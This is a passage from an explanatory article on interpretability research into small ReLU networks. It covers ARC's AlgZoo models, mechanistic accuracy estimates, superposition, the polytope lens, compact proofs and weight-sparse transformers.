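| 4 | 3 | 32 | 12 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 160 | 95.3% |

The accuracy is for lists of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

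Writing out the steps one after another gives an ordinary deep network with one hidden layer per step. The 432-parameter network becomes ten layers of 16 neurons, with one new number entering at each layer, so the first number in the list passes through all ten layers and the last through only one.

All the layers share the same weights, as in the tent network. There, the repetition let a reader replace 1,024 pieces with a one-line rule, but repetition helps only if the reader understands the repeated step.

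Tracing one list through the 432-parameter network takes 2,624 multiplications, which a patient person could do in a day. This is about a fifth of the work required for the aircraft-sized network.

### The 10-parameter network

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. Call the two hidden neurons A and B. ARC first rescaled them, without changing the network's function, so that the input has a weight of 1 into A and −1 into B. After the first step, A outputs the first number, x1, if it is positive and 0 otherwise, while B outputs −x1 if x1 is negative and 0 otherwise.

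The next step depends on W. The weight from each neuron to itself is between −1 and 0, and the weight from each neuron to the other is at least 1. If x1 is positive, the totals at the second step are therefore

- A: x2 − p·x1
- B: r·x1 − x2

where p is between 0 and 1 and r is at least 1. The signs in V mean that the score for position 2 minus the score for position 1 is βB − αA, where α and β are positive. The two totals divide the inputs into three regions:

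| Inputs, when x1 > 0 | Neurons on | Score for position 2 minus score for position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x2 below p·x1 | B | βr·x1 − β·x2 |
| x2 between p·x1 and r·x1 | A and B | (αp + βr)·x1 − (α + β)·x2 |
| x2 above r·x1 | A | αp·x1 − α·x2 |

The difference should be positive when x2 is smaller than x1 and negative when it is larger. The top row is always right, because x2 is less than x1 and r is at least 1. The bottom row is always right for a similar reason. So whenever only one neuron is on, the network gives the correct answer, and we don't need the exact weights to know this.

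The middle row covers inputs that are close together, and it gives the right answer for all of them only if its two coefficients are equal. ARC found that they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. When x1 is 1, for example, the network should switch its answer at x2 = 1, but it switches at a value within about 0.0005 of that. Three similar regions cover negative values of x1.

These facts are enough to calculate the error rate. Doubling both inputs doubles both scores and leaves the answer unchanged, so only the direction of the point (x1, x2) from the origin matters. Every direction is equally likely when the inputs are normally distributed. The network makes mistakes only between the line x2 = x1 and the line where its scores are equal. The slopes of these lines differ by about 1/2,048, so the angle between them is about 1/4,096 of a radian. There is one wedge of this size on each side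 of the origin. Together the two wedges cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π radians in a circle, or about 1 part in 13,000. ARC ran the network and measured an error rate very close to this.

A person who follows this argument can do all three tasks for the network, and knows which inputs it gets wrong.

### Two tests of understanding

Few explanations of networks are as complete as this one, so researchers need a way to judge incomplete ones. ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate, an estimate of the network's performance deduced from its weights rather than from sampled runs. A very crude mechanistic estimate of the 432-parameter network's accuracy is 10%, because the network chooses among ten positions. ARC judges an estimate by two tests.

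One test compares the mechanistic estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, testing it on 1,000 random lists typically gives an accuracy within about 0.7 percentage points of the true figure. This takes around 2.6 million multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. To pass the test, the mechanistic estimate has to come at least as close on average.

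A single estimate might be close by luck. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to noticeably change the accuracy, then averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Averaging over networks from separate training runs is a better check but takes more compute.

The 10-parameter network passes this test easily. Its estimate takes a few operations, whereas someone would have to test about 13,000 random inputs, on average, to see one mistake.

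ARC's other test, surprise accounting, adds up how many coincidences an explanation relies on. A yes-or-no check that could equally well have gone the other way adds one bit of surprise, and an agreement to within 1 part in 2¹¹ adds 11 bits. Any surprise that remains about the network's actual accuracy also counts, but here it is close to zero because the calculation was almost exact. ARC's tally for the 10-parameter network is:

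| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 bits |
| Whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring sign | 4 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one neuron on | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients nearly agree in the two regions with both neurons on | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

Full understanding requires the total to be no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. This number roughly measures how unlikely it would be to find such a good network by chance. If the explanation needed far more bits, it would be treating facts with a common cause as separate coincidences.

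ARC says that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the amount of optimisation, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. Nobody has measured that amount independently, so this part of the argument is less certain than the error rate. The tally may count four bits twice. In the top row of the earlier table, the coefficients are βr and β, so the check that r is at least 1 already shows which is larger. The same is true of the other three regions with one neuron on, and removing the four duplicates would reduce the total to 36 bits.

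### Symmetry in the 32-parameter network

ARC describes its analysis of the 10-parameter network as "pretty 'brute force'", because it went through the regions one at a time. This approach would soon fail for deeper networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The explanation would then have more bits of surprise than the weights have bits of information, and would take longer to produce than a good estimate from sampling.

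Even the network with four hidden neurons has 12 ReLUs with 4,096 conceivable on-off patterns, though many of these may never occur. ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights.

In the 10-parameter network, the regions for negative x1 mirror those for positive x1, with A and B swapped. If the corresponding weights were exactly equal, this symmetry would reduce the number of regions to check from six to three. When they are only roughly equal, relying on the symmetry introduces an error that the explanation has to account for.

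George Robinson and Jacob Hilton, two of the researchers, wrote up the details in separate notes. Hilton's notes give two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and amounts of computing. ARC reports that it could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. It thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it was for the smaller one.

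### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

Checking regions was no longer practical for the network with 16 hidden neurons, even with symmetries. ARC instead looked for groups of neurons that depend mainly on one another. After rescaling, it found that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. Writing N2 and N4 for their outputs and x for the number that has just arrived, each step is approximately

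- new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)
- new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

where the right-hand sides use the outputs from the previous step.

These formulas keep track of the largest number so far. We can show this with the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. If a is larger than b, both sides equal a − b, and otherwise both equal 0.

Suppose N2 + N4 equals M, the largest number so far (or 0 if every number has been negative). The new N2 is ReLU(M), which equals M because M is never negative. The new N4 is ReLU(x − M), which equals max(x, M) − M. Their sum is max(x, M), the largest number so far including x. Both neurons start at 0, so the sum is correct at the start and stays correct at every step.

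Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on this pair:

- new N7 = ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)
- new N6 = ReLU(N2 − x)
- new N1 = ReLU(N2 + N4 + N6 − N7 − x)

By the same identity, N7 is the largest number so far minus the latest number. N6 and N1 are the same, except that the maximum excludes the second-latest number for N6 and the third-latest for N1. ARC calls these quantities leave-one-out maxima.

With exact weights, the list 0.4, 1.5, 0.9, 0.2 would give:

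| Step | x | N2 | N4 | N7 | N6 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

In the last row, N7 is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. N1 leaves out the 1.5 from step 2, so it is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The difference of 0.6 means that the largest number was at step 2 and the second-largest was 0.6 lower. N6 leaves out the 0.9 from step 3, which doesn't change the maximum, so it equals N7.

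The explanation stops there, leaving 11 neurons unexplained. Most of them are strongly connected to many others, so ARC could not separate them into small groups in the same way.

ARC also has not worked out how much error the approximations introduce. If the weights that preserve the running maximum were 1.01 instead of 1, a large first number would appear to grow by about 9% over the next nine steps. This could easily change the order of two similar numbers. ARC says such errors matter more for the more complicated neurons.

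ARC therefore knows roughly what five neurons do but can't derive the 95.3% accuracy from the weights. It expects that a successful estimate would have to combine this analysis of individual neurons with the earlier region-by-region approach, and that a program would have to carry out most of the estimate.

### Hand-built networks for the same task

Although the explanation was partial, ARC used it to design a better network by hand. This network has 22 hidden neurons, computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. By the same formula as before, it has 726 parameters, though some may be zero. Its designers know what the neurons are for, but tracing it could take almost twice as many multiplications as tracing the trained network with 16 neurons.

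The larger network is therefore easier to understand than the smaller one, although both take in ten numbers over ten steps and use ReLUs throughout. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the weights matters more here than the network's size. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the trained network has to fit the task into fewer neurons and may have to use each one for several purposes. Understanding the design is also a lower standard than ARC applies to trained networks. ARC gives no mechanistic estimate for the 22-neuron network, so knowing what its neurons are for may not be enough to explain why it reaches 99% rather than 97%.

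The smallest network allows a fairer comparison, because ARC's hand-built version has exactly the same shape as the trained one. All its weights are 1 or −1. After two steps,

- A = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- B = ReLU(x1 − x2)

and the scores are A − B for position 1 and B − A for position 2. But A − B is just x2 − x1, whichever neuron is on. The ReLUs cancel out, and the network follows one linear formula everywhere and is always right.

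The task with two numbers therefore doesn't need ReLUs, but training produced a network with six regions that makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. To understand the trained network, a reader has to check that the six formulas agree closely enough, which is harder than noticing the subtraction in the hand-built one.

For lists of three numbers, ARC's analysis also led to a hand-built network, with 99.99% accuracy compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

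### Attempts by forum readers

ARC posted its challenge on the forum LessWrong, where at least two readers tried to explain the 432-parameter network. One found that three quantities largely predict the signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the other neurons: the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how many steps ago the largest arrived. A formula using these accounted for 99.2% of the variation, but only about 95% for some subsets of the data.

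This fits ARC's account of the leave-one-out maxima. Each maximum ignores one step, so it equals the largest number so far unless that number arrived at the ignored step, in which case it equals the second-largest. The network must output the position of the second-largest number, but the reader did not know how it tracks that position and had not examined ten of the neurons.

Another reader, Martin Keane, looked at the whole network. When he set all but the two largest numbers in a list to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. Disabling almost any part of the network reduced its accuracy sharply, so it evidently uses all its neurons.

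In Keane's description, the hidden neurons' outputs follow a spiral from step to step, and the output weights V convert the angle along the spiral into a position. He called this a "phase wheel". An adjustment about a quarter of the size encodes whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

Another participant asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy by deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane responded by working out which ReLUs are on at each step. The on-off sequence was fairly stable after a large number arrived, so he could merge the later steps into a single matrix, much as OpenBox merges layers. Each pair of positions of the two largest numbers had its own matrix, and a list of ten has 90 such pairs. When the largest number came first, three directions accounted for 94% to 98% of the variation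 in the scores. When it came second, a single direction accounted for 87% to 93%.

These findings are substantial, but the simplified lists leave out the cases that are hardest to explain. The network makes no mistakes on the simplified lists, so an explanation of those lists alone would predict 100% accuracy. The actual accuracy is 4.7 percentage points lower because the eight smaller numbers interfere. In the discussion, neither reader estimated the accuracy from the weights.

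### Progress on networks with random weights

ARC's next results concerned untrained networks. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, presented a method for calculating a network's average output from its weights. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is an ordinary network of layers.)

The exclusive-or network is a small example of this idea. If x1 and x2 are independent and have standard normal distributions, their sum is normal too, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41. A standard formula then gives the average outputs of h1 and h2 as about 0.56 and 0.20, without running the network on any inputs. The average of y is therefore about 0.56 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.16.

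This calculation is exact for one hidden layer. In later layers, the totals are not exactly normally distributed, because the earlier ReLUs set negative values to zero. But when a layer is wide and its weights are random, each total is the sum of many small, nearly unrelated contributions, so it is still close to normal. Wu and colleagues start from this approximation and track the most important departures from it. Tracking more departures can make the estimate more accurate, but it takes more computation.

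ARC's best methods outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 on random ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and by a factor of around 10 to 100 with four hidden layers. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the methods often do worse than sampling because ARC has not tried to make the programs fast.

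By the sampling test, ARC's methods succeed on a random network with four hidden layers of this width, even though it has 327,680 weights, about 760 times as many as the trained network that ARC could not explain. The random weights have no purpose for a reader to discover, but their lack of pattern makes averages easy to predict.

The difference may not be entirely due to training, since the 432-parameter network is also much deeper for its width. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on depth divided by width. This ratio is about 0.02 for four layers of 256 neurons and about 0.6 for ten steps with 16 neurons. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling for narrow or very deep random networks.

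ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that training causes a separate problem because it can make particular, complicated relationships between neurons important, and the method doesn't track these. In the running maximum, for example, neurons 2 and 4 are useful only because of the exact way they interact, so treating them as two typical neurons would miss that interaction.

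Wu and colleagues found a hint of this problem when they used their estimates to train a small network to copy a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the weights stop being random.

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the next task is to update the estimate after each training step. The estimator would receive "advice" about which relationships to track, and the advice would change with the weights. This remains a plan. When ARC announced a contest in late May, four months after publishing AlgZoo, it still described designing good estimation methods for trained networks as challenging, "even for tiny models".

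The contest, which offers $100,000 in prizes, is also limited to random ReLU networks. AIcrowd, which runs it with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The second uses 16 layers of 1,024 and closes to submissions on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Better methods for deep random networks would help with one of the two obstacles but wouldn't explain how the trained network finds the second-largest number.

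### Is the standard too strict?

A reader could object that ARC's tests are too strict. Someone who knows what neurons 2 and 4 do has learned something real about the network, even if they can't calculate its accuracy to within a percentage point. They can predict how those neurons will respond to a new number, and they know enough to design a better network. Most people who say they understand a machine couldn't derive its failure rate from its parts.

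ARC's tests also don't measure whether an explanation helps people follow the network, so an unhelpful explanation could pass and a helpful one could fail. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) say in *Competing with sampling* that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. A program would read it, not a human. They contrast their aim of "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most other researchers want.

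Relaxing the tests isn't straightforward, however. With unlimited computing, a program could list every region and add up the errors in each, which would give the right accuracy without revealing any pattern. Comparing the estimate with sampling that uses the same amount of computing rules this out for all but the smallest networks.

Requiring an explanation to predict a number also exposes gaps that a persuasive description can hide. A formula that accounts for 99.2% of the variation in four neurons does not predict how often the network is wrong, and neither does a description of the network's behaviour when only two numbers matter, though both sound nearly complete.

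Accuracy is an average, so two networks can both be right 95.3% of the time and make different mistakes. A good estimate of accuracy alone therefore doesn't show what either network will do with a particular list, and it can't replace a verifier's proof about every input. ARC's explanation of the 10-parameter network was more informative than the estimate it produced, because it identified the inputs that cause mistakes.

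ARC now puts less emphasis on full understanding than on matching sampling, which it generally considers easier. It would still regard matching sampling as a major breakthrough for most of the larger AlgZoo networks. The strictness of surprise accounting is open to debate, but the 432-parameter network remains unexplained by the easier test too.

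## How trained weights hide structure

ARC's researchers gave each neuron in their hand-built network a role. Training only reduces the error, and a trained neuron may end up with several roles.

Some trained neurons have one clear role. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that detect curves. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

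One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several features. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a curve.

### Two features in one number

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a toy model that squeezes a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to recover it. Each feature is 0 with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model computes

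- h = Wx
- x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x lists the features and h is the shorter list. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the same weights store a feature and recover it. Training reduces the squared error between x′ and x, giving more weight to features that the researchers have marked as important.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden number. With W = (1, −1) and no bias, h is x1 − x2, and the recovered features are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h):

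| x1 | x2 | h | Recovered x1 | Recovered x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The model makes a mistake only when both features are present. Someone who sees that h is 0.3 can't tell whether x1 is 0.3 and x2 is 0, or x1 is 0.8 and x2 is 0.5.

Sharing is worthwhile if such collisions are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the errors for two independent features that are each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The shared version gets both features wrong when both are 1, so its average squared error is 2p². A model that stores only x1 and always outputs 0 for x2 has an average squared error of p. If p is 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 when only x1 is stored.

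The final ReLU makes this possible. Without it, the best linear formula for recovering either feature from h explains only half of that feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues found that a linear version of their model never gains from storing more features than it has hidden numbers.

Three features can share two hidden numbers if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, with value t, the totals before the final ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero. If all three features have the same value, their directions cancel and both hidden numbers are zero, just as when no feature is present. Training produced triangles like this one, as well as opposite pairs, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these neat shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model.

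### The same shape with different training data

Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the hidden layer and trained networks with 10 features and 5 hidden neurons. For each level of sparsity they show, they trained 1,000 networks and picked the one with the lowest error. Each neuron tended to represent one feature when features were often present, but more neurons represented several as features became rarer. All the networks had the same depth, width and number of inputs, so in this experiment only the training data determined whether a reader could label the neurons.

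Elhage and colleagues point out that the experiment has a weakness, because copying features doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer and the network uses one only when it has to. They therefore trained another network to compute the absolute value of each feature, which does require ReLUs. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so a separate circuit for each feature would take two neurons.

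The trained network shared neurons between features instead. Shi and colleagues describe how it limited the resulting interference. Where one neuron raised an unrelated output, another lowered that output enough to make the total negative, and the final ReLU set that total to zero. Either connection would look pointless to a reader who examined it alone.

Superposition doesn't make it harder to trace one input, but it does make the other two tasks harder. Suppose an output should copy one feature but also picks up 99 others, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If every feature changes by 0.01 in the worst direction, the output changes by 0.109, about eleven times as much as if it depended only on the feature it should copy. Elhage and colleagues found that their models became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful changes as superposition formed. A person who tested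 one feature at a time could easily miss this vulnerability.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. Two neurons could store x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Both would respond to both features, but a reader could recover each feature exactly by adding or subtracting the two values. People can also see patterns that mean little. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others, in which the examples that scored highest on random combinations of neurons looked coherent about as often as those for single neurons. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained networks comes from superposition.

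### Computing with shared neurons

Later theory concerns how much a layer can compute when its neurons are shared. Suppose every input is 0 or 1 and the network must compute "xi and xj" for every pair of inputs. The obvious design uses one neuron, ReLU(xi + xj − 1), for each pair, or 4,950 neurons for 100 inputs.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) presents a design that tests whether both inputs in a pair are 1. With enough inputs, it can use far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron adds up a random selection of inputs and subtracts 1, so it is on when at least two of its inputs are 1. The next layer tests whether x1 and x2 are both 1 by averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both.

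Suppose each neuron has a one-in-ten chance of connecting to any given input. If only x1 and x2 are 1, all the neurons in the average output 1, so the answer is 1. If only x1 and x3 are 1, the answer should be 0, but about a tenth of those neurons also connect to x3 and output 1, so the average is about 0.1. The answers stay close to 0 or 1 as long as few inputs are 1 at once. No neuron belongs to any particular pair, so someone examining the neurons one by one would not find the "and" that the network computes.

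The number of neurons grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor alone is about 25 billion for a million inputs. That is less than the 500 billion pairs, but we can learn little from it about networks of a practical size.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that computing features takes many more neurons than storing them. As Shi and colleagues summarise the result, a layer can store N sparse yes-or-no features in about log N neurons, but a network design that must be able to compute any ordered list of N "ands" needs at least about √(N log N) neurons if its depth and the precision of its weights are fixed. Specifying one of the possible lists takes about N log N bits, and a layer of n neurons has only about n² weights to hold them, so n² must be at least about N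 log N. A network built for one particular list may need fewer neurons.

These designs don't show that training would find anything similar. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about this that began in 2025, when Braun and colleagues trained 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Their network had a lower error than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the target outputs slightly mixed the features. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing, although each of their curves came from a single run.

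Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained networks on the unmixed task using different measures of error. With squared error, the network handled half of the 100 features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it handled all of them imperfectly. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The task and the number of neurons were the same, so the error measure determined whether the neurons were shared.

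The shared version also had a short description. Its weights followed a pattern so regular that an approximation with three adjustable numbers came within 13% of the trained network's error. Superposition had left this structure intact but hidden it from anyone reading one neuron at a time.

The researchers knew what the 100 features were, but nobody knows the features of most trained networks, so people look for them with tools such as sparse autoencoders. High scores for these tools can be misleading. Shi and colleagues reported that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

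### Groups of linear regions

Black and colleagues argue that neither single neurons nor directions (weighted combinations of neurons) are the right units for describing a network, because both leave out what the ReLUs do. In a network with no ReLUs, scaling up the values in one layer would not change which class scores highest. In InceptionV1, scaling up the values for a picture of a cougar changed the prediction to cheetah, because neurons in later layers can switch on or off as their totals grow. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only within some range, and the direction doesn't show where that range ends.

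An alternative, the polytope lens, starts from the sets of values that share an activation pattern. Within each set, the later layers apply one affine formula, so moving a given distance in a given direction always has the same effect. Neighbouring sets should have similar formulas, so a group of them might serve as a unit with one meaning.

Black and colleagues derived two predictions from this and tested them on image classifiers and language models. They expected a polysemantic direction to pass through several groups of regions that each had a single meaning. They also expected borders to be denser where the meaning changes, for example on the way from one picture's internal values to another's. They report that the results supported both predictions.

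The main difficulty is the number of regions. One late layer of InceptionV1 has 40,768 values, and even a two-dimensional slice through that space contains a dense set of region borders. Black and colleagues accept that polytopes are far harder to reason about than directions and are worth using only if they give better predictions. Grouping regions helps only if someone can find the groups without listing every region and can explain what each group does. When Sudjianto and colleagues merged the regions of their credit network, they got one or two readable formulas but lost the exact description.

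The polytope lens doesn't seem to have become a standard method. Shi and colleagues sort the methods for recovering features into four families: probes for a known property, sparse dictionaries such as autoencoders, simpler replacements for parts of a network, and decompositions of the weights. None uses linear regions as its basic unit. Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, who helped develop the polytope lens, later worked on decomposing weights. *REALM*, which fits simple models to groups of similar activation patterns, is closer to the polytope lens.

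### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Another approach is to measure how much an explanation shortens some task, whatever units the explanation uses. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose the task of proving that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Someone who knows nothing about the network has to run it on every input, but knowing how it works should make a shorter proof possible.

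The results come from 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. These transformers have no ReLUs, and they are not piecewise linear because their attention weights each number using softmax, a curved function. The results are therefore about explanations in general, not ReLU networks in particular.

The transformers work in a simple way. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so the largest number dominates, and the network then copies it to the output. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

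| Proof strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million lists | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees because the explanation was only approximately true. The main pattern in the attention weights was about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the rest were not zero. A short proof can't check how the rest combine, so it has to assume the worst possible combination, as interval arithmetic does when it bounds a ReLU network. The gap between 70.2% and 99.92% therefore reflects how much the short explanation leaves out, not a loss of accuracy in the network.

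Length alone isn't a good measure either. Another proof of about 2 million operations, which left out one refinement, guaranteed only 34.9%. Gross and colleagues found that proofs based on more faithful explanations of the network tended to give tighter bounds. They see the build-up of small errors with no known structure as the main obstacle to using such proofs on larger models. ARC faces a similar problem with its 432-parameter network.

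### A ReLU layer as numerical integration

Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) found a short description of a ReLU layer in a model that performs modular addition. In this kind of addition, numbers wrap around, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. They interpret the layer as carrying out numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles.

A simplified version shows how a ReLU layer could do this. Each number is a point on a circle, given by its angle, and the network needs the sum of two angles. Adding the coordinates of the two points gives a point in the direction halfway between them. Its angle, u, is half the sum, so the network still has to double it. No linear formula can turn the cosine and sine of u into the cosine of 2u.

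Give each neuron its own angle φ, spread evenly around the circle. The neuron computes ReLU(cos(u + φ)), which is possible because cos(u + φ) is a weighted sum of cos u and sin u. Its output weight is proportional to cos 2φ. With many neurons, the total approaches the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(u + φ)) · cos 2φ dφ = (2/3) · cos 2u

taken over the full circle. The result is the cosine of the doubled angle, apart from a constant factor. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose width is the gap between neighbouring values of φ. When u is 0, the exact answer is 0.667. Eight neurons give 0.785 and 24 give 0.678.

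The 24 neurons go through 24 activation patterns as u goes round the circle, and each pattern has its own formula. Someone could learn all 24 formulas without noticing that together they double an angle, just as a reader of Aytekin's tree could miss that its five formulas approximate x². Extra neurons would lengthen the list of formulas but make "doubles an angle" a more accurate description, so width makes a network harder to understand only for a reader who doesn't have such a description.

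### Do short descriptions make sense to people?

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) build a general theory on this idea in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They want an explanation to be as short as possible while still matching each part of the network closely. They count what it takes to describe the parts and their connections, as well as what it takes to explain those parts to a person.

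A compressive refinement rewrites a network with simpler parts but keeps its function the same. Turning the untidy exclusive-or network back into the one with whole-number weights would be a small example. A refinement shortens the whole explanation only if it shortens the description of the network by more than it lengthens the explanation of the parts. It could fail to do this if the new parts were fewer but less familiar.

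The hope that both costs usually fall together rests on a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, within some limit on complexity. The reasoning is that a system that performs a task well probably relies on the same regularities that people use to think about the task.

Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression helps if the measure of length already ranks networks in the same order as the difficulty of explaining their parts. Finding such a measure is the hard part, and it remains unsolved. Their proofs don't assume the conjecture, which is difficult to test because it doesn't specify which behaviour is important or where the limit on complexity lies.

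### Does the difficulty come from the task?

Some defenders of neural networks think the difficulty of understanding them comes from the task rather than the weights. A model that predicts any kind of text has to represent much of what people write about. On this view, any system that did the job equally well would be just as hard to understand. Converting networks into decision trees showed that changing the form does not by itself solve the problem.

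The network that encodes a logic formula supports this view. Its weights are tidy, but checking whether any input satisfies every clause is as hard as it would be with the formula written on paper. The results on sparsity partly support this view, because how often features occur is a property of the data.

However, networks that do the same task can differ greatly, and the task can't explain those differences. The two exclusive-or networks compute the same function, but one is much easier to recognise. The two 50-neuron networks had the same task and size, but only one shared its neurons across all 100 features. ARC's hand-built networks are clearer and more accurate than the trained ones.

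These tasks are very different from modelling language, so they don't show that a readable system could match a large language model. Such a system might be an ordinary program with a chess engine, a rhyme checker and a long list of labelled facts. Nobody has built one that performs as well. It would also be too long for anyone to read in full, and to that extent the defenders are right. But a reader could look up the fact that penguins live in Antarctica, change it, and have a good idea of what else would change.

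A task that involves a million facts needs a long description in any form, but each neuron may not need to mix a dozen of them. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition behaves like a noisy copy of a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, a network could in principle have parts that are easy to understand, but it may need to be much larger. Training for sparse weights is one way to find out how much larger.

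## Training networks that are easier to follow

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to follow. This helps them test explanations of the difficulty by changing the weights or the nonlinearity and seeing which tasks become easier. They can also measure how much accuracy the change loses or how much extra computing it needs.

### Sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero. They expected this sparsity to reduce superposition, because a neuron with few connections is less able to mix unrelated features.

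After every training step, the researchers kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number of nonzero weights gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set about three-quarters of the values passing between parts of the network to zero.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do the task while the rest of the model stayed at its average value.

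The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only a circuit badly damaged the sparse model's performance on the task, so the model did depend on that circuit.

At a fixed width, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider network therefore isn't necessarily harder to follow if it has the same number of nonzero weights.

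The researchers also interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about one researcher-day each. They chose circuits that looked simple. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to choose the matching closing mark.

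A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues used the weights to make a "what if" prediction: a very long list would dilute this average, and the model would close nested lists with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The prediction concerned only one behaviour of the model.

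The circuits don't explain everything that their parts do. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts the researchers left out of their simplified account have another 1,217.

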